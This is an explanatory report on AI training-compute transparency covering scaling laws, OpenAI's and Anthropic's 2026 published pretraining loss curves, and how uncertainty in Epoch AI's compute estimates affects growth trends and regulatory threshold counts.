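Wan and colleagues expected the EU's requirement to make companies more open about training data from 2026. The requirement has produced many more documents. According to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), only four providers had published summaries by March 2026, all for small or open-source models. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries from at least 28 providers, including Microsoft, which had declined to take part in the Transparency Index.

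The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but has found none for, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It may have missed some summaries, because each provider publishes its own and there is no central register, as Maynard explains in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*.

The best grades went mostly to small European projects. Pleias, a French developer, received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

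But the grades measure how well a provider describes its data, which has little to do with whether outsiders can calculate compute. DeepSeek-V4's pair of grades is among the lowest on the list, below GPT-6 Astra's, yet DeepSeek's technical report gives both numbers needed for the parameter formula.

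## Scaling results kept inside companies, and the loss curves published in late 2026

Companies also withhold research results that apply to many models. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its parameters, data or compute, are among the most valuable. A developer with a reliable scaling law can choose a model's size before spending tens of millions of dollars on training it. OpenAI published its scaling laws in 2020 and DeepMind published its own in 2022, but leading companies have since kept most such results private. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made a partial exception by publishing the loss of successive models.

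### How a scaling law works

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity.

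In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss follows a simple curve if a developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data:

loss ≈ (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

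Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in 2022, after training more than 400 models. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. One of their formulas, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, was:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. For DeepMind's own two models, the formula gives:

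Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Having too little data added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as being too small did. Chinchilla did better with about the same compute because DeepMind made the model smaller and trained it on more tokens.

Publication also let outsiders correct mistakes. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind this formula from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. The constants they estimated still supported the paper's main advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

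### What OpenAI showed and withheld in 2023

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains a scaling law of the same kind:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the constants to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. If the leaked compute total for GPT-4 is right, none of these models used more than 2.15 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 1% of GPT-3's total.

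Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used a formula to predict the model's final loss on code from the company's own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was accurate, and OpenAI made it without looking at partial results. OpenAI wanted such predictions because a run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to repeat with different settings.

The company also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

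OpenAI had shown that it could predict loss, but outsiders could not use what it published to plan or measure a training run. The chart gave compute only relative to GPT-4's, so a reader can see roughly how much loss falls when compute grows tenfold, but not how many FLOP it takes to reach a given loss. The curve would look the same whether GPT-4 had taken 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. Other developers also could not place their own models on the chart, because they did not have the OpenAI code used as test data.

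OpenAI did something similar in September 2024 with its first reasoning model, o1. It published a chart showing that accuracy on mathematics problems rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, but the compute axis had no numbers.

### Publication delays and what remains public

Google also tightened the publication limits it had reportedly set in 2023. The Financial Times, citing unnamed current and former staff, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

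Six months is a fairly short delay, and DeepMind had waited longer to publish its Gopher paper. The stricter review probably matters more, because a paper that fails it may never appear, and researchers may not bother to write up work they expect managers to block. Outsiders can't count unpublished papers, so they can't tell how much research the policy has held back.

Public research on scaling has continued elsewhere. A group led by Niklas Muennighoff found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, which matters to developers who are running out of data. Meta also published an account of how it chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

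Scaling laws for reinforcement learning took longer to appear. The best-known attempt is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Meta and several universities. They measured the share of problems a model solved. Because that share cannot exceed 100%, they fitted an S-shaped curve with three main numbers: the score at which progress levels off, the compute needed to get halfway there, and the steepness of the climb. They found that some choices of method raise the final score, while others only help a model reach it sooner.

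The largest run in the study took 100,000 GPU-hours, and its later results followed a curve fitted to its earlier ones. That is a lot of compute for published research, but only about 0.3% of the chip-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The public therefore knows most about small and medium runs. Companies that have done much larger runs know whether the curves still predict results at that scale.

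### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed loss as a common measure that developers could use in setting safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold figures.

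The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, plus one unreleased internal OpenAI model. They show each model's loss on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the internal model. By Raschka's definition, these losses are equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of about 40%, 47% and 48%.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out the internal one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the decline at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from o3's loss of 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about 11 months at the later one.

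The factor of seven depends on how the lines are drawn. Other reasonable fits give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. That spread is not surprising with 13 models in total, only a few of them from 2026.

If a company's methods stay the same and its compute grows by a constant factor each year, the part of the loss that compute can remove shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss falls by less each year. If the loss instead fell faster, then compute began growing faster, methods improved faster, or OpenAI changed what it released or measured.

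### Could it be a measurement error?

The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI itself describes the test set as small.

According to the post, the published losses also may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 and the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, for an average loss of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 900 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file just as well. That 0.10 difference equals more than four years of progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026.

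An uncorrected tokenizer change would hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early trend look too flat. It would not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. OpenAI may also have trained newer models on code that closely resembles the test set, even if it kept out the test files themselves. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole break in the trend, but both could affect its size.

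### Catching up after a stall

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) offered a simpler explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI could have applied two years of ordinary improvements together, in larger training runs on chips it already had.

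gw called this the explanation to beat and faulted METR for leaving it out. It fits the timing well, since Spud appeared close to the bend in METR's fitted line. It also fits the long flat stretch, in which GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. But the comment depends on public remarks and industry reporting, not on OpenAI's training records.

A loss curve ordered by release date also partly reflects which model sizes a company chose to sell, not only what it could train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than o3's, and later went back to models with higher loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scores about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore knew how to reach that loss at least a year before it became normal for its products. Epoch AI had already concluded that GPT-5 took less training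 compute than GPT-4.5.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, welcomed Pachocki's figures, noted that companies rarely share such data and said he was "responding in kind". The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists many of the values. It dates the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released the model on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

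| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The endpoints for released models hardly support the article's description of the curve as much steeper in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November. Using the internal model as the last point roughly doubles the recent rate to 0.043, but that mixes models dated by their release with one not yet released. METR added the fairer comparison to its post and found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in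 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

This is some evidence that OpenAI was catching up. If a general advance in training methods had caused the whole break, Anthropic's curve would probably have bent more sharply too.

The losses reported for Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) cannot be compared directly because each company used its own test data. Repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text, and the choice of tokenizer also changes the average loss. The slopes of the loss curves cannot be compared directly either, since a drop of 0.01 on one dataset may represent more progress than a drop of 0.05 on another.

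### What loss misses

Loss measures the model's performance after pretraining, before most reinforcement learning. The next table compares loss with a capability score from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
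| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 update | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan used such cases to argue that loss alone would be a poor basis for limits on development. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public uses them, so small differences between the companies mean little. Comparisons between models from the same company avoid this problem.

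The equal losses help people who track compute identify models that may share a pretraining run. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which supports Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The three Claude Sonnet versions also match one another. If models share a pretraining run, a compute total should count that run once and then add the extra reinforcement learning for each version. Equal losses could still be a coincidence, particularly when the company rounds them.

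Capability scores and pretraining loss have also begun improving faster at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in that period. When its loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change in trend.

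METR's researchers suggested a reason in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token. On most tests, models can write many tokens of reasoning before they answer, and some models use those tokens better than others. OpenAI could have improved its models' use of reasoning tokens in 2024 and 2025 and their token prediction in 2026, so test scores rose more steadily than either skill. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

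### Larger runs or better methods

A better training method has much the same effect on loss as extra compute. If new methods make each operation worth three old ones, a run of 10^25 FLOP reaches the loss that the old methods would have reached with 3 × 10^25. Researchers call the second figure effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better methods

Readers can at best infer effective compute from loss. A 30-fold increase in effective compute could come from a run 30 times as large, a run three times as large with methods ten times as efficient, or better methods alone. OpenAI's curve is consistent with all three, because the company published no compute figures, parameter counts or token counts with it.

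Even effective compute is hard to infer. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, and ignoring any loss that compute cannot remove, lowering the loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 30 times the effective compute. With an exponent of 0.1, it would take 5.5 times. OpenAI presumably knows the right exponent for its own code but has not published one for these models.

Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. This would show which drops in loss came with larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an invented example to show how a company could measure improvement in its methods. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It then uses its 2025 scaling law to calculate how much compute the old methods would have needed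 to match the new model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. To repeat this calculation, an outsider would need the old methods' scaling curve as well as the new model's compute.

Some methods also help more in larger runs. As an illustration, Davidson suggests that splitting a model into experts might improve efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. Part of the 3.3-fold gain could therefore come from the larger size of the 2026 run. To remove this effect, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

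Davidson wants AI companies to publish these scaling results because they bear on whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. The results would also help outsiders estimate a model's training compute from its loss. Anthropic's curve currently has no compute axis, and the closest substitute is the company's remark that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

### How far ahead private knowledge is

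The new curves show roughly how far internal models are ahead of released products. By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it released about three months later, on 9 November. The November internal model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, seven points above Fable 5.2.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is only three to six months behind the best closed models, which suggests that most of what a developer needs is public or can be rediscovered quickly. But the gap in knowledge may be larger than the gap in models, because a developer can also catch up by distilling a rival's model without learning how the rival trained it. The companies could also hold valuable results about runs much larger than DeepSeek's, which DeepSeek has had no need for. A gap of several months in methods seems plausible, but a gap of several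 years is hard to reconcile with how quickly open-weight developers have followed.

Private research can also be wrong. The companies that trained oversized models before Chinchilla presumably had unpublished experiments. If DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla result to itself, others might have wasted compute for longer, and outsiders could not have known they were doing so.

The most direct test would be for companies to release their scaling laws after a delay, with dates, so that researchers could compare each one with the public literature of the time. Independent evaluators could also check current results without publishing them. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's, mainly to test unreleased models. If the companies also let these evaluators see training records, the evaluators could find out how much of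 the fall in loss since February 2026 came from larger runs.

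## How missing figures have made compute trends less certain

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published have no compute axis, so anyone tracking the growth of training compute still needs outside estimates, usually Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

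Growth in training compute over ten years or more is fairly well established, but growth over the last two or three years is not, because estimates for the newest closed models involve the most guesswork and several of those guesses could be wrong in the same direction.

### What the confidence labels mean

In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a compute estimate labelled Confident should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, one labelled Likely within a factor of 10, and one labelled Speculative within a factor of 30. (The technical documentation gives the last factor as 31, rounded from 10^1.5.) For a model listed at 10^26 FLOP, Confident means roughly 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. Speculative means roughly 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so the true value could be below the EU's threshold or 30 times California's.

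Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the institute redefined the labels Confident, Likely and Speculative on 19 June 2024 as 90% confidence intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one record in ten. Before that, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, a record was Confident if the developer or another source had reported all the inputs, Likely if Epoch AI had to assume some of them, and Speculative if the estimate needed several assumptions that could be wrong.

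The same estimate can get different labels under the old and current definitions. If Epoch AI knows the chips and the training time but has to guess utilisation, the record could have been labelled Likely under the old guide. Under the current rules it should be Confident, because guessing utilisation adds little error. A change in the mix of labels around June 2024 could therefore come from the new definition, unless Epoch AI relabelled every older record.

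### How many figures are uncertain or missing

Epoch AI does not appear to have published the share of records with each confidence label by year. Anyone could calculate it from the downloadable database, but the result would be hard to interpret. The label reflects the least certain figure in a record, and Epoch AI ignores blank fields. A record can therefore be labelled Confident if the developer published only the training compute. If Epoch AI then adds a rough guess at the number of parameters, the label could change to Speculative, even though the compute figure is no less certain.

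There is no good evidence that the share of models with no compute figure has risen. In 2023 it was 26 of 70 notable base models, or 37%. Epoch AI found that the number of notable base models with a figure had grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for all notable base models, so the missing share has fallen over the long run. It could still have risen since 2022. The figures also include Epoch AI's own estimates, so the missing share can fall even while developers disclose less.

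Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP shows which developers' training compute is hardest to estimate. It uses a different set of labels: high-precision, low-precision and speculative.

| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative, with a figure | Speculative, no figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
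| All others | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate, compared with nine of the 14 from other developers. The eight models with no figure all came out in 2024 or 2025. Falling disclosure is one possible reason, but the kind of model matters too. Three of the eight generate video and three are reasoning models, and Epoch AI does not think it can reliably estimate the compute of either kind from test scores.

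Missing figures can also create a false trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the largest reported parameter counts staying near 1 trillion for three years. The leading American companies had stopped reporting theirs, so the plateau probably reflects which companies still publish parameter counts rather than the actual size of the largest models.

### How random errors affect a growth rate

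To see how much the labels matter, suppose that 20 models come out at even intervals over three years and that their true training compute grows exactly 4.5-fold a year. Any departure from that trend must then come from errors in the estimates.

Analysts usually measure growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute. The first step is to turn a label into a standard deviation, σ, on that scale. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. If 90% of estimates are within a factor k of the truth, then:

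σ = log10(k) ÷ 1.645

Confident: log10(3) ÷ 1.645 = 0.29

Speculative: log10(31) ÷ 1.645 = 0.91

The next step is the standard error of the line's slope:

standard error = σ ÷ √(sum of squared distances of release dates from their average)

For dates spread evenly over three years, the average squared distance from their mean is 3² ÷ 12 = 0.75, so the sum for 20 models is 15. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the slope. For Confident estimates, this margin is 0.147, and 10^0.147 = 1.40, so the range runs from 4.5 ÷ 1.40 to 4.5 × 1.40. For Speculative estimates, the factor is 2.88 instead of 1.40.

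| Label on all 20 estimates | σ | Standard error | 95% range for annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.075 | 3.2-fold to 6.3-fold |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.157 | 2.2-fold to 9.1-fold |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.234 | 1.6-fold to 13-fold |

An analyst with Confident estimates would at least know that compute was growing quickly. If the estimates were Speculative, the doubling time could be anything from about three months to a year and a half, so the data might not show a slowdown from 4.5-fold to twofold growth a year.

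Adding more models improves precision slowly, since it would take about 195 Speculative estimates to match the precision of 20 Confident ones. Covering a longer period helps much more. With 40 Speculative estimates spread over six years, the range would be 3.1-fold to 6.5-fold, nearly as narrow as for 20 Confident estimates over three years. Random errors therefore have little effect on a trend that starts in 2010, but they make it very hard to tell whether growth has changed recently.

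Real data would be less precise than this, because models released at the same time also differ in size.

### When errors share a direction

The calculation assumes that some estimates are too high, others are too low, and the errors mostly cancel. Shared errors do not cancel. Suppose the estimates are accurate at the start of the three years and drift steadily until they are three times too high at the end. Each year's apparent growth is then too large by:

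3^(1/3) = 1.44

True growth of 4.5-fold a year would look like 6.5-fold. Adding models would make the result more misleading, because their estimates would have the same drift and the range would narrow around the wrong figure. With 200 Confident estimates, an analyst would report growth of 5.8-fold to 7.2-fold a year and rule out the correct figure.

A constant error does not affect a growth rate. If every estimate were three times too high, the trend line would be higher but just as steep. An error that increases over time distorts the growth rate, but less so if it increases slowly. If estimates gradually became three times too high over 15 years, annual growth would be inflated by only 8%. If the same drift happened over the six years since 2020, growth would be inflated by 20%, and the true rate would be about 4.2-fold instead of fivefold, which is still inside Epoch AI's interval.

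Estimates based on test scores are the most likely source of drift. Epoch AI fits a curve relating test scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its scores. Because training methods keep improving, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of a newer one.

The error could become large within a year or two. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better methods and data cut the compute needed to develop an equally capable model by about a factor of three each year. If nobody updated the curve, it would overestimate a model's compute about threefold one year after the release of the models used to fit it, and about ninefold after two years.

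Epoch AI estimated some models' compute from their test scores, using curves fitted only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It did not estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because the model came out too long after the ones used to fit the curves. Keeping the curves current requires newer models with published compute, and most of those now come from open-weight developers.

Epoch AI tested the method by withholding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. Five of the seven estimates were too high. The largest overestimate was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24, but its estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. Seven tests are too few to establish a bias, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low.

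The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 may have been too low by a larger margin. The model's test scores implied 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's later hardware evidence gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed. If the later range is right, the earlier figure was too low by a factor of between two and nine. Estimates based on test scores will be too low for models that perform poorly for their compute and too high for efficient ones.

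Estimates that rely on the same source can also share its errors. Epoch AI used GPT-4 as a reference point for Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5, but GPT-4's own figure comes from a leak. A mistake in the leak would carry over to both estimates.

### Anthropic's statement as a test

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Kaplan added that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, announced the compute figure the same day. According to backslashN on LessWrong, McCandlish also clarified on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

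Anthropic did not give a total for any one model or name the estimates it meant, so nobody can calculate an average error. However, the statement's effect on one careful estimate is visible.

Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, he concluded that several of those models were probably below 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high. He cut his estimate of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and of training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. In the parameter formula, those changes give:

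Before: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov's hardware assumptions changed by the same factor of about four. He now assumes half as much chip capacity, the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the speed. He chose these inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so they are not independent evidence of what the company did. Still, a few reasonable assumptions, each wrong by a factor of two or less, can multiply into a fourfold error.

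An error of that size can greatly change the estimated growth rate over a short period. Epoch AI lists Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If an Opus model released about two years later took 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, compute for Anthropic's Opus line grew 4.3-fold a year. If it took 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the apparent rate falls by half, to 2.1-fold a year. All three compute totals are guesses.

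Epoch AI had been more cautious, listing Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labelling the figure speculative and giving a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic's statement does not cover that model, which came out in 2025, but it makes the lower part of the range more believable. The labels look reasonable in this case, since even an estimate four times too high would be well within the error allowed by the "Speculative" label. The worry is that many estimates may all have been too high.

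However, the statement covers only "most" models. If a company released nine models that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and one that took 5 × 10^26, it could truthfully say that most were below 10^26, but a trend in the largest training runs would depend entirely on the tenth. Nesov thinks that, besides Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could be exceptions, and he uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. So the statement is good evidence that people overestimated the training compute of many of Anthropic's products, but weak evidence about its largest run.

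### Counting models above a threshold

When compute estimates are uncertain, it can be unclear whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and identified another 22 that it believed were below but could not rule out. If all 22 were above, the count would be 55. The count could also be lower than 33, because eight of the models on the list had estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 or less. Two of those eight, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had estimates based on test scores, and an error of average size could put either below the threshold.

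Random errors in compute estimates usually inflate the count of models above a high threshold, because there are usually more models just below the threshold than just above it. If 40 models are slightly below and 12 slightly above, and errors put a quarter of each group on the wrong side, ten models move up and three move down, so the count is 19 instead of 12.

The count above 10^26 FLOP is smaller and even less certain. Only two models on the mid-2025 list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had figures that high, and the probable range for Opus 4 extends well below the threshold. The count excludes GPT-4.5, although the later hardware evidence suggests it should have been included.

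Forecasts start from these counts. Kumar and Manning predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 and 80 in alternative scenarios. Anthropic's statement makes the lower end more likely, since it excludes most of one leading company's 2026 releases from the count.

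A shared error mainly changes when a forecast comes true. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threefold overestimate is the same as being ahead by:

log(3) ÷ log(4.5) = 0.73 years

If every estimate were three times too high, the 30 models expected by the start of 2027 would arrive about nine months later, in autumn 2027. That delay is modest for a forecast that extends to 2030, but it would matter to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire for 2027.

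Missing figures also affect forecasts of the number of notable models. The yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate had fallen slightly since 2021. Delays in adding new models to the database could explain this decline, but so could developers no longer publishing their figures. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario assumes that delays explain all of it and projects 310 notable models in 2030, compared with 162 in the median scenario.

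Epoch AI argues that models without compute figures make little difference to the projected total. Extrapolating the trend for all notable base models gives 155 models in 2030, compared with 140 if only those with known compute are counted. This is reassuring about the total number of models but less so about the number above a high compute threshold, because Wan and colleagues found that developers are most secretive about their largest models.

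A threshold set relative to the largest run would be less sensitive to shared errors. If a rule covered every model with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and all estimates were three times too high, the same models would still qualify. Epoch AI's median projection is 11 such models in 2030. However, the count would depend on the estimate for the largest model, whose developer may disclose nothing.

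### Separating better methods from more compute

Errors in training compute figures also distort estimates of how fast training methods are improving. Researchers usually calculate the rate of improvement by dividing the growth in effective compute by the growth in actual compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and actual compute seems to grow fivefold, methods appear to improve threefold a year. But if drifting estimates have inflated the growth in actual compute by a factor of 1.44, actual compute really grew about 3.5-fold and methods improved about 4.3-fold.

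Overestimating compute understates how much researchers improved their methods. Consistent with this, Kaplan attributed the low totals to Anthropic's methods improving so quickly that its models needed less compute than outsiders assumed.

Published estimates of progress in compute efficiency differ a lot. Epoch AI estimates about threefold a year, while Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many tests into a single scale of ability. Over three years, the first rate makes each operation worth 27 old ones and the second makes it worth 216. The combined scale does not depend on any assumption about compute, but to turn it into a measure of efficiency, researchers still need to know how much compute each model took.

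If an analyst estimates a closed model's compute from its test scores, then uses that estimate to measure how much ability the developer got from its compute, the reasoning is circular because the result only reflects the efficiency the analyst assumed. Epoch AI marks such estimates and warns researchers to exclude them from any study of the relationship between compute and test scores. But this removes many of the leading closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the remaining data is better evidence about open-weight developers than about the companies with the most advanced methods.

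The size of the error matters for some proposed international agreements. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would publish their advances in training methods. The plan assumes that someone monitors every computing cluster large enough to use those advances dangerously. If the best models need less compute than people thought, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

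### Comparing the United States and China

Stanford HAI reports that American models still take more compute to train than Chinese ones, but says the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not directly reported their totals. That is slightly too broad, since Meta published its total for Llama 3.1 405B, but it is true of the companies that release the most models. OpenAI and Google together released 31 notable models in 2025, compared with 30 from all of China.

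The Chinese figures tend to be better. In Epoch AI's list of 33, three of the four Chinese models have high-precision estimates, compared with six of the 26 American ones. A ratio between two estimates carries the errors of both. If both are Confident and their errors are independent, the ratio should be within a factor of about 4.7 of the truth 90% of the time. If the American figure is Speculative and the Chinese one is Confident, the factor is:

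10^√(log10(31)² + log10(3)²) ≈ 37

An apparent tenfold American lead would then be consistent with no lead at all.

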